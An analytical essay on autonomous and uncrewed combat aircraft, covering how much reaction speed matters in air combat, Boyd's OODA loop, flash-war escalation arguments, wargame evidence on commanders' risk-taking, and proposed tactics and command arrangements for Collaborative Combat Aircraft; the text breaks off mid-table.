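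A few seconds can still decide who wins. The side that fires first may force its opponent to turn away before shooting. But if both aircraft keep coming and one fires nine seconds after the other, the later missile will be only about six kilometres from its target when the aircraft that launched it is destroyed. By then the missile may well be steering by its own radar, so both aircraft could be lost.

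### How air combat moved to long range

The long approach matters more than the gun pass because guns now account for few air-to-air kills. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) compiles 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013. Of the 520 gun kills, 490 came before November 1973. Of the 498 victories claimed after that, missiles account for 440 and guns for 30.

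Stillion admits that the kill counts are unreliable, because pilots sincerely claim more kills than they achieve. In one seven-month period of the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed to have shot down 45 Soviet-flown MiG-15s but had shot down only 19. Stillion argues that each weapon's share of the kills should still be roughly right, which seems fair for a change this large.

His evidence that most modern fights begin beyond visual range is weaker. The database has only 59 victories since 1990, and more than half come from the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition heavily outnumbered the Iraqis in the air. Even in that war, just under half of the engagements between fixed-wing aircraft (16 of 33) took place beyond visual range. He has firmer evidence that hard manoeuvring had become rare, since it happened in only four of these engagements.

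Fighting at longer range gave pilots more time, even though jets are much faster than propeller aircraft. Stillion estimates that a Second World War fighter attacking from behind took about 35 seconds to get from the point where its victim might see it to gun range. On the first day of the Gulf War, Lieutenant Commander Mark Fox was flying to bomb an Iraqi airfield when a radar aircraft warned him of two MiG-21s 28 kilometres ahead, approaching at supersonic speed. They were 45 seconds away. Stillion writes that Fox and a companion each destroyed one within 20 seconds.

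Twenty seconds looks slightly too short, because a missile averaging 1,000 metres per second would need about 21 to cover that gap, even with the target flying towards it. The twenty seconds may therefore have been counted from some point after the warning. Either way, the two pilots must have spent very little of that time deciding. An agent in Fox's seat might have saved a few seconds, far less than the warning had already saved him.

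### Waiting to know who it is

Identification often takes longer than the decision to shoot. American fighters over Vietnam carried radar-guided missiles that could in theory hit a target from any direction beyond visual range, yet Stillion counts only two confirmed kills at that distance. Crews flew close enough to see their targets because they could not otherwise reliably tell a MiG from the many American aircraft nearby, a problem that faster reactions would not have solved.

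Identifying a silent contact is hard partly because friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy ones. On the first day of the 1991 air campaign, the coalition flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraq, while the Iraqis flew just over 100 fighter sorties. If the coalition's transponders worked 95% of the time, at least 65 friendly aircraft would have failed to answer. A silent contact would then have been friendly about two times in five, so an agent that treated silence as proof of an enemy would have decided very quickly but often mistaken friendly aircraft for hostile ones.

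The coalition solved this by identifying targets earlier. Its E-3 radar aircraft could watch jets take off from Iraqi bases, which showed whose they were, and radioed the information to the fighters. In 27 of the 33 engagements, a radar aircraft gave the fighters the target's identity and position before they had detected it, when it was on average more than 130 kilometres away. Pilots then found the target on their own radar at about 78 kilometres and, in the long-range fights, fired at about 18. At Fox's closing speed, the 60 kilometres between detection and firing take more than a minute and a half.

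Software could do some of this work faster. Stillion suggests that a network could automatically check whether any friendly aircraft's mission would put it where an unknown contact is. That might replace a slow exchange of radio calls, if the mission list is up to date.

Data links also add delays. A radio signal covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, but aircraft have to share the channel. Link 16, the main NATO data link, organises its traffic in 12-second frames, so a reported position may be several seconds old. A jet at 300 metres per second moves 3.6 kilometres in 12 seconds, which is a tolerable error for steering towards a distant formation but far too large for aiming a gun.

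### Where machines could save more time

Several aircraft working together lose more time to coordination than to slow reactions. Suppose a flight leader assigns four targets by voice, and each instruction and its acknowledgement take six seconds. The exchange lasts 24 seconds, and in that time the two sides in the earlier example close by more than 14 kilometres. Software on a working link might assign the targets in about a second. That would save roughly a third of the 67-second approach, while the quicker reaction saves less than 1%. The real gain would be smaller, because experienced pilots agree much of this before take-off.

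Coordination also keeps aircraft from wasting shots on targets that others are already attacking. If four aircraft each pick one of four targets at random, they leave an average of 1.3 targets unattacked. Coordination can also help aircraft locate a target faster. A lone jet with only an infrared sensor has to manoeuvre to judge a target's distance, but two jets 20 kilometres apart can calculate it at once by comparing their bearings to the target.

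There is some evidence that shared information matters more than reflexes. Stillion cites a RAND study by Daniel Gonzales and colleagues (2005), in which pilots in simulated air combat more than doubled their kill ratio when they had a data link as well as voice radio. All the pilots were human, so faster reactions cannot explain the difference.

The gap should widen as more aircraft take part. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared coordinating a swarm of thousands of drones to playing a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. People would need a new way of organising themselves to play it, while machines might coordinate directly. Scharre expects such swarms to take decades, and the comparison exaggerates what a flight of four jets would gain. The advantage also depends on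 communication between the aircraft, because if an enemy jams their link, each must guess what its teammates are doing.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the military enthusiasm for speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his briefings, describes a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop. A pilot observes the opponent, interprets the situation, chooses a response and acts, which changes what the opponent sees. Boyd wanted his side to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, to get inside the opponent's loop.

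If one pilot needs two seconds per cycle and the other needs three, the slower pilot is always responding to a situation that the faster one has already changed. Boyd expected this to confuse the slower pilot, who would over-react to some threats and under-react to others.

One of Boyd's examples was the success of the American F-86 against the MiG-15 in Korea. His editor gives the traditional kill ratio of ten to one, but the Soviet records that Stillion cites show 19 MiGs lost for 14 F-86s over seven months. In that period at least, any advantage in tempo the Americans had helped them much less than they believed.

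The usual objection is that a faster decision cycle doesn't help when the agent's information is wrong. An agent that mistakes a decoy for a fighter will keep following the decoy, even if it corrects its course ten times a second. Modern jammers can record a radar's signal and send back copies that look like extra aircraft. The enemy can use these false targets to steer an agent that responds instantly to each one.

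Boyd would probably have agreed. In his slides, he calls orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act, and he recommends distorting the opponent's observations as well as moving fast. In another slide, reproduced by Slightly East of New (2010), a website on his ideas, he writes that whoever "can handle the quickest rate of change" survives, which is as much about coping with change as about speed. Later readers did much to shape the simpler version, in which the faster side wins. *Influence strategies*, on the same site, notes that he did not define the loop on paper until his last work, finished in January 1996. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes how a reading based on tempo and initiative came to underpin the Pentagon's plans for linking its forces.

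Given this objection, an agent at long range may do better to use the nine seconds it saves on coordination to take another look at the target, although the distance between them will shrink by about five kilometres in that time. A gun pass is too short for another look, so any error in the agent's picture of the situation is likely to remain until the fight is over.

### The flash-war argument

In Boyd's theory, one side gains an advantage by acting faster than the other. If both sides use fast machines, neither gains much, and people on both sides may no longer be able to follow events. Defense One (2015) warned that autonomous weapons reacting to one another could turn a single engagement into a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs responded to one another's sales, then recovered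 most of the loss almost as quickly.

Scharre has developed the argument furthest. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to suspend trading when prices move too quickly. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop a fall in prices in 2010, but no authority can impose a pause on enemies at war. Scharre also fears an arms race in speed, in which each side removes people from decisions because it expects the other to do so, even if the machines decide badly.

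The argument confuses speed with escalation. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. One exchange multiplies the force in use by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and ten exchanges multiply it almost sevenfold. If each side responds 10% more weakly instead, ten exchanges reduce it to about an eighth. The speed of the machines determines whether leaders have ten days or one minute to notice what is happening, but it doesn't change either result.

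Fast machines are therefore most dangerous when their rules make them hit back harder than they were hit. No air force can fully test for this, because the outcome depends on the enemy's software as well as its own. Scharre adds that a person can follow an ambiguous instruction, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, but he doubts that a machine would understand the consequences as a person would.

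### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a crisis between countries with AI and autonomous forces, in which human commanders could choose how much autonomy to allow. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

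The human players helped create the danger by changing their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a government might move warships closer to a coast. This kind of threat works by making escalation harder to stop, so an accident becomes more likely just when the crisis is worst.

The game shows how unwanted escalation could happen, but it provides little evidence of how likely it is. RAND calls the work exploratory and asks for more games with other scenarios. Any wargame of this kind relies on assumptions about how the machines behave and how soon they act, and those assumptions may produce much of the result. The summary findings also don't compare the game with the same crisis played at human speed, which a test of speed would need.

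Later games have improved on parts of this but have not settled it. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran in 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The trial varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, so it concerned human uncertainty more than machine speed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. If it lies in the machines' judgement, slowing them down would give people more time to intervene but would not correct that judgement.

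### What stops an air fight

Physical limits weaken the flash-war analogy. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a fighter soon runs out of missiles and fuel. If four jets carry two missiles each and half of the missiles hit, the formation can destroy about four aircraft before it runs out. According to Stillion, a common F-16 engine burns about 55,000 pounds of fuel an hour with its afterburner on. An F-16 holds roughly 7,000 pounds internally, enough for less than eight minutes at that rate, though it would last longer at high altitude or lower power.

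Distance also slows the spread of the fight. A formation 600 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, needs more than half an hour to arrive. Commanders can use that time, and the time needed to refuel and rearm, to try to stop the fight from spreading.

Because of these limits, jets alone seem unlikely to escalate a skirmish into a full-scale war within seconds. The limits matter less when ground-based missiles or other aircraft are already in range, because those can join at once. A fast data link can also spread a mistake as quickly as a correct target, so one false identification might send a dozen aircraft after the same airliner.

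The limits also don't prevent the first shot. In the example above, an aircraft could be destroyed within about a minute of detection, before either government knew there was a fight. That loss could not be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades after the 2010 crash.

This makes it worth preventing the first encounter from going wrong. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed systems. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such encounters even if China refuses the rules or later breaks them. If much of the danger comes from how a side's own machines respond, that side can reduce it without the other's consent.

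## Do commanders accept more risk when no pilot is aboard?

People decide whether to send an autonomous aircraft into a fight, whatever risks its agent has learned to take once there. Commanders judge whether a dangerous task is worth risking an aircraft. Political leaders decide whether to begin a confrontation with another country, and whether to retaliate if they lose an aircraft in it. The stakes of each decision are lower when no pilot is aboard, but the effects can work against each other, because a government that sends drones more freely may also be more willing to accept their loss without retaliating.

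### What a task has to be worth

In money alone, a task is worth flying when its value *V* is greater than the price of the aircraft *C* multiplied by the chance *p* of losing it:

V > p × C, or p < V / C

If destroying a certain radar is worth $10 million, then on price alone a commander could accept up to a 10% chance of losing a $100 million crewed fighter, or up to a 40% chance of losing a $25 million uncrewed jet. If the commander also counts the pilot's death or capture as a $100 million loss, the limit for the crewed fighter falls to 5%. Few officers would put a number on a pilot's life, though the effort they make to rescue pilots implies that they value it highly.

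These prices are roughly realistic. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* puts recent American F-35s at $80–110 million each. The Air Force wanted a CCA to cost about a third as much, or $30 million. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programmes, said it was beating that target but gave no price, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The service has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in 2027, which would pay for around 40 at just under $25 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. Some of that money will go on spare parts.

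CSIS recounts that an earlier research programme aimed for a price of only $3 million per aircraft. At that price, a commander could lose an aircraft in every attack on such a radar and still gain more than was lost, so the aircraft would be expendable. At $25 million, the aircraft are only attritable, meaning that a commander can plan to lose some but needs most of them back.

### Why a small fleet changes the answer

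Losing a jet costs more than its purchase price when a replacement takes a long time to arrive. Suppose the jet would have flown ten more missions during that wait, each worth $10 million, and no spare aircraft can fly them. The loss is then the purchase price plus up to $100 million in missions not flown.

| Aircraft | Highest acceptable chance of loss, counting price only | The same, also counting ten tasks left undone |
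|---|---|---|
| $100 million, crewed | 10% | 5% |
| $25 million, uncrewed | 40% | 8% |

Neither column includes the value of the pilot. On price alone, the commander can accept four times as much risk with the uncrewed jet, but only 1.6 times as much if lost jets are replaced slowly. Most of the uncrewed jet's remaining advantage would then come from having no pilot aboard rather than from its lower price.

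The number of aircraft planned matters for the same reason. If all 150 CCAs planned for the end of the decade flew once a day and 40% of those flying were lost each day, the Air Force would lose 60 on the first day, more than the 2027 budget is likely to buy. After five days it would have about 12 left. At the same rate, the 500 planned for 2032 would fall to about 39 in five days. If the loss rate were 10%, about 89 of the 150 would survive the five days.

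A 40% risk of losing the aircraft may make sense for one important flight, but a commander who accepted it routinely would soon run out of aircraft. People can miss this when they call an aircraft "attritable", because the word refers to its price, not to how many the factory can deliver.

The service already tolerates losses in peacetime. DefenseScoop reports that a General Atomics prototype crashed during a test in April 2026 after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The drones were flying again about a month later, and Helfrich said the crash did not influence the decision to give the company a production contract.

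### Aircraft sent to absorb missiles

Penney (2022) argues in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* that planners can accept higher losses of uncrewed CCAs and so use them more aggressively, even as "missile sinks" that use up the enemy's missiles. She is a researcher at the Mitchell Institute, a Washington think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for a larger Air Force.

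Her best argument is that when a pilot dies, the force loses experience that takes years to rebuild, whereas a replacement CCA arrives with exactly the same skill as the one it replaces. She says this depends on the Air Force buying enough of the aircraft, and the fleet arithmetic above suggests that 150 would not be enough for a long campaign.

Using an uncrewed jet to absorb missiles can also be a bad trade. If a $25 million jet is lost to a $1 million missile, the enemy will want to repeat the exchange. The sacrifice makes sense when the missile would otherwise have threatened something more valuable. For example, a missile with a 30% chance of hitting a $100 million fighter represents an expected loss of $30 million, plus the danger to the pilot, so losing the uncrewed jet instead is slightly better. The sacrifice also makes sense if the enemy is running out of missiles.

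The Mitchell Institute later explored these ideas in a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Teams of American military and industry experts sent CCAs ahead of crewed aircraft to confuse Chinese air defences and draw their fire. The result fits Penney's argument, but it is limited evidence of how commanders would behave. No CCA was in service, so the organisers had to assume what the aircraft could do and what they would cost. Players also did not have to fight the following month without the aircraft they lost, as a real commander would.

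### The Reapers lost over Iran

In the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, real commanders had to decide whether to risk aircraft with no pilot aboard. Losses of the MQ-9 Reaper show what commanders will risk when nobody is aboard, but not how well software fights, because a crew on the ground flies the aircraft. Commanders were already used to losing Reapers before the war. According to Defence Industry Europe (2026), Houthi forces in Yemen shot down at least seven in March and April 2025, and three or four more are lost in a typical year to accidents, weather and failed communications.

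Reapers fly slowly and often low, which makes them easy targets. By March, Iran had brought down about ten, yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reported that using them had helped keep crewed American fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. Commanders kept sending them, and total losses eventually reached at least 45, a quarter of the prewar fleet, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the potential cost at more than $1.3 billion and quotes an official who said that an unspecified number had crashed after their operators lost the link.

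The response to a lost crew was very different. After Iran shot down an F-15E in early April, the rescue operation involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers, according to figures from President Trump reported by Task & Purpose. An A-10 attack aircraft took enemy fire during a search and went down, though rescuers recovered its pilot. Air Force Times reports that two MC-130J transports then could not take off from a forward airstrip inside Iran, so American forces blew them up. The transports cost more than $100 million each, so the pair was worth six or seven Reapers at $30 million apiece.

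A crew therefore adds to the cost of a lost aircraft even when everyone survives. The rescue also endangered many more people than the original flight had. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general now at the Mitchell Institute, told Task & Purpose that he would much rather send in MQ-9s and lose "robot planes" than mount such a rescue.

The Air Force can send out MQ-9 Reapers every day only while it has enough of them. Lieutenant General David Tabor told lawmakers in May that it had 135 left. The Washington Times (2026) reports that General Atomics closed the production line for that model in 2025 and was offering a newer version at about $30 million. The Air Force was stripping some Reapers for parts and trying to buy back old ones. General Wilsbach nevertheless told Congress in June that the Air Force was "not in a crisis with the MQ-9", and Tabor said the remaining aircraft could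 still keep up continuous patrols in several regions.

These counts are hard to reconcile. If 45 aircraft were a quarter of the fleet, the Air Force began the war with 180 and now has 135. But Tabor gave the figure of 135 in May, and in July a defence official said only about 30 had been shot down. Either Tabor's figure already accounted for unannounced losses, or the fleet is now smaller than 135.

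The Pentagon has responded by looking for cheaper aircraft, and it still expects to lose many of them. Ars Technica (2026) quotes a notice to industry that called it "unsustainable" to rely on aircraft costing over $30 million against cheap air defences. In September the Air Force set a price goal of $10 million for the Reaper's successor (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost*). It wants 500 of these aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). According to Janes, Lieutenant General Chris Niemi, who oversees the service's modernisation, said that the lost Reapers would take years to replace and that the United States needed a "more attritable" mix of aircraft.

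On this evidence, commanders accept more risk when no pilot is aboard, and they kept accepting it for months. Without drones, they would have left some of the Reapers' tasks undone, but it is unclear from the war how many they would have given to crewed aircraft.

### Seven teams and one missile

In a crisis between countries that are not yet at war, the loss of a single aircraft can start a war. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. A fictional country called Katunia had fired a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a neighbouring ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three were told that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four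 people aboard had died.

| What the team did | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces for wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for standard statistical tests, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether the aircraft they lost was crewed or not, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

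The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". On the teams that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and some players treated recovering the bodies as automatic. But the drone teams worried more about America's reputation than Lin-Greenberg had predicted. They still wanted to respond, and chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force or moving later flights away from the border.

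One drone team planned to protect future drone flights with fighter escorts. That would have put pilots back in range of the same missiles, and the next shootdown might have killed someone. The team also threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again, so its restraint after the first loss might not have lasted through a second.

The crewed aircraft differed from the drone in two other ways, which weakens the comparison. Four people had died, and the aircraft cost about $17 million, compared with just over $4 million for the Predator. Lin-Greenberg addressed the deaths in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. He varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose stronger responses for the crewed aircraft even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone do not explain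 the difference. The price might still explain some of it. A player who joked that Katunia was helping to retire old Predators might have been less relaxed about losing a new $25 million jet.

All the players were on the American side, and nobody played the opponent, Katunia. The games therefore measure what officers would recommend at first, before the opponent responds or a president with other concerns overrules them.

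### Shootdowns outside the laboratory

Real cases mostly show the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg opens with these two cases because they were otherwise so similar, although the jet was also far more valuable than the drone.

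The loss of a crewed aircraft does not always lead to retaliation, however. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon ordered no strikes. Fear of a wider war can evidently keep a government from retaliating even after a crew has died.

On 20 June 2019, with tensions already high because the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that the US Navy was operating near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone cost about $130 million, more than many crewed fighters. President Trump said afterwards that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

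The World (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a war. That is plausible but goes further than the evidence. By Trump's own account, American forces were about to strike three Iranian sites when he called them off after hearing that about 150 people might die. He thought this was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. His advisers had therefore prepared to use force over a drone, and restraint depended on Trump's late decision. The expected Iranian deaths might also have weighed on him if a crewed aircraft had been lost, though probably less.

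Later events make this explanation more convincing. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia. It bombed the militia, and days later an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Six months earlier, the same president had launched no strike over the loss of a $130 million Global Hawk. Other things had also changed, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, but the contractor's death seems to have mattered more than the price of the aircraft.

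### Does cheaper risk mean more frequent force?

Critics of armed drones worry more about how confrontations begin than about retaliation. Their argument starts from the claim that uncrewed aircraft reduce the risks of using force. They clearly reduce the risk of casualties on the sender's side, but not the risk to the people being attacked, and perhaps not the risk that the fighting spreads. However, neither of those last two risks weighs on voters at home the way a captured pilot does.

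The argument then assumes that leaders use force more often when they have less to lose. Lin-Greenberg cites research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider (2017) on presidents' attitudes to risk, and surveys by Sarah Kreps (2014) and by James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2018). He summarizes this work as showing that American presidents and the American public are both more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. This preference increases the number of confrontations only if it leads presidents to attack when they would otherwise have done nothing, rather than to choose a drone for an attack they had already decided to make. Public support may also depend less on casualties than critics assume, since Lin-Greenberg notes other studies in which people cared more about an operation's aim and its chance of success.

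Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, contains better evidence of extra missions. According to Schleusener's summary in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Lin-Greenberg found that both superpowers used uncrewed aircraft in the Cold War for reconnaissance that would have been politically impossible with crews aboard. Schleusener also points to Azerbaijan's reliance on drones in its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, but this example is less useful because the two sides had been fighting over that territory for decades and Azerbaijan might well have attacked without drones.

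Commanders are more likely to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, but opponents are also more likely to fire on it. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot a drone down. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* gives a recent parallel. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

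Lin-Greenberg accepts most of the critics' argument but disputes its last step, that more confrontations will produce more wars. In a February talk, reported in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), he argued that drones make leaders quicker to begin a confrontation, which he called "moral hazard", but that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate, which he called "escalation control". He therefore expects "more but milder conflicts".

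Removing the pilot may make confrontations more common but less likely to escalate, so the total danger depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each crewed confrontation has a 4% chance of becoming a war and each uncrewed one has a 1% chance. Switching to uncrewed aircraft would then reduce the risk of war only if confrontations became less than four times as common. Nobody has measured either probability. The wargames are evidence that the chance per incident falls, but they don't show by how much, or how many new incidents leaders would start. I think Lin-Greenberg has the better evidence on retaliation, while the critics are probably right that force becomes more frequent. Neither side can yet show whether there would be more wars or fewer. Even a mild confrontation can also kill people on the ground, and a count of wars avoided leaves out those deaths.

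Lin-Greenberg writes that drones do not prevent war. He also thinks restraint has a limit, because repeated losses may provoke a harsher response once they begin to weaken a country's forces. A country with few drones would reach that point sooner. Although a small fleet makes a commander more careful with each aircraft, it may also lead the government to respond more harshly to a loss.

His theory also covers drones that replace crewed aircraft, but a CCA is meant to fly alongside them. In 2019 an Iranian general said that an American patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the Global Hawk and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. Trump publicly thanked Iran for holding fire. A country that shot down a CCA escorting an F-35 would find it much harder to claim that it had spared the pilot on purpose. The pilot, seeing a missile coming towards the formation, would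 have only seconds to guess which aircraft it was aimed at.

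## How do tactics and doctrine change?

Most fighter tactics are compromises between destroying the opponent and getting the pilot home. Pilots often keep their radar off to avoid detection, fire from farther away than they would like, and turn back once the missile can guide itself. A commander who can accept losing the aircraft can drop some of these compromises, though a small fleet limits how often this is possible. Most of the resulting tactics are still proposals. The US Air Force is only beginning to fly CCAs with crewed fighters, and people inside and outside the service disagree about who should command them.

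### Five jobs for an aircraft that may not return

In 2023 General Charles Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, suggested that CCAs could attack targets, gather intelligence or jam enemy signals, according to MOAA's *‘Collaborative Combat Aircraft’*. Planners also discuss using them as decoys and as shields for crewed aircraft.

A CCA used as a forward sensor flies ahead and searches, which is dangerous because its radar reveals its position. The radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance to the target, and the echo weakens again on the way back, so the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. An opponent with a good receiver can therefore often detect the radar before being detected. If a CCA searches from 50 kilometres ahead, the enemy will probably find it first, but the pilot behind it can leave the fighter's radar off and still see 50 kilometres farther.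 With the two sides closing at 600 metres per second, that gives the pilot about 83 seconds of extra warning.

A CCA carrying missiles can fire from closer than most pilots would choose. Against an approaching target, launching from 20 kilometres instead of 40 cuts the missile's flight from about 31 seconds to 15, so the target has about half as long to escape. The CCA can also keep flying towards the target to send the missile corrections, when a pilot would normally turn away. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 analysis of how to command these aircraft, predicts that an F-35 with two CCAs carrying missiles and decoys would shoot down more aircraft than an F-35 alone, even with a similar number of weapons. It does not test this prediction, but the closer launches are one reason to believe it.

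Jamming is also more effective at close range. A jammer 25 kilometres from a radar delivers 16 times as much power to it as the same jammer at 100 kilometres, so a small jet close in can jam a radar as well as a much larger aircraft that stays out of range. But jamming gives away the jammer's position, and some missiles can home in on the signal.

Decoys make the enemy waste missiles or switch on radars that would otherwise stay hidden. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American drones and gliding decoys flew towards Baghdad, Iraqi crews turned on their radars, and American missiles homed in on the radars. An armed CCA should be a better decoy, because the enemy cannot safely ignore it even after recognising what it is.

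CCAs can shield crewed jets during a retreat. CSIS imagines a flight leader who finds more enemy fighters than she expected and orders her CCAs to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back to regroup. A human wingman could do the same, but few leaders would want to give that order. CSIS also suggests that CCAs could escort Tomahawk cruise missiles past enemy fighter patrols, a job for which hardly anyone would risk a pilot.

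These jobs draw on the same aircraft, so a CCA lost as a decoy cannot later fire its missiles. Some jobs also need much more capable software than others. Browne and colleagues criticise studies that assume more "iron in the sky" must help, however crude the autonomy. They argue that extra sensors and shooters add little if the aircraft cannot interpret the fight around them. This is a serious objection to sending CCAs ahead to search and shoot, but a much weaker one to using them as decoys, which mainly have to be in the right place.

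### One mission with four CCAs

Suppose an F-22 pilot leads four CCAs on a sweep to clear enemy fighters from an area. One CCA searches, one jams and two carry missiles. Nobody has yet flown such a mission from start to finish, so the table combines parts of real tests with plans that three Air Force officers described in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel discussion.

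| Stage | F-22 pilot | The four CCAs | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Studies the plan | Receive the plan, airspace limits and rules of engagement as data | Planners set the task, and ground crews load the weapons |
| Take-off | Leaves from one base | Leave from another | An operator on the ground supervises the CCAs |
| Rendezvous | Takes control with a tablet and data link | Confirm each order and keep a safe distance | The ground operator hands over control |
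| Search | Assigns a patrol area and keeps the F-22's radar off | One searches ahead while the others hold position | A radar aircraft's crew compares contacts with known friendly flights |
| Attack | Judges a contact hostile and approves a shot at it | One jams, and another gets into position and fires | The radar aircraft's crew warns of new arrivals |
| Return | Hands control back | Fly home and land | Pilots and engineers review what the software did |

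The pilot in this plan gives the drones broad orders, which they carry out themselves. In a test announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 Avenger to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a patrol and carry out a simulated engagement, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). The MQ-20 is an older drone that was standing in for a CCA.

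Over the summer, crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot's commands as "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test used a pairing the Air Force plans to use in service, since the F-22 is to be the first fighter that works with CCAs. But it involved only one drone, and the Air Force released no measure of how well the drone carried out its orders or how much of the pilot's attention it took.

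The pilot's attention may limit how many CCAs can join a mission. If each one needs a five-second instruction every minute, three take up a quarter of the pilot's time and eight take up two-thirds. Proposed ratios range from three to eight drones per fighter, and the Air Force's current figure is unclear (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). On 1 December Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said that the mental load was already overwhelming operators, and that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data".

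Colonel Helfrich told the AFA panel that pilots who first tried the controls in a simulator wanted to see and direct everything the CCA did. After watching it perform hundreds of times, and especially when they had harder tasks of their own, they asked for less information and gave broader orders. He took this as growing trust. It could also be the narrowing of attention that busy pilots generally show, which would look the same to an observer. Researchers could test this by having a CCA make errors and measuring how long the pilot took to notice.

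The Emerald Flag exercise should be a harder test than the October flight. Trevithick and Altman report that it would be the first live run of the whole sequence of steps with CCAs, though on a small scale. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes Australia's MQ-28 flying with an F-15EX fighter in a large Pacific exercise earlier in the year, but formation flying reveals little about tactics.

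### From the cockpit or from a command centre

In the mission above, the CCAs take orders from the pilot who flies with them. They could instead take orders from an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs a whole air campaign. A pilot can respond quickly to what is happening nearby, while the centre sees the wider campaign and can move aircraft to where they are most needed. CSIS works through three fictional campaigns against an equally strong opponent and concludes that the better choice depends on the mission.

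| Mission | Who CSIS thinks should direct the CCAs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
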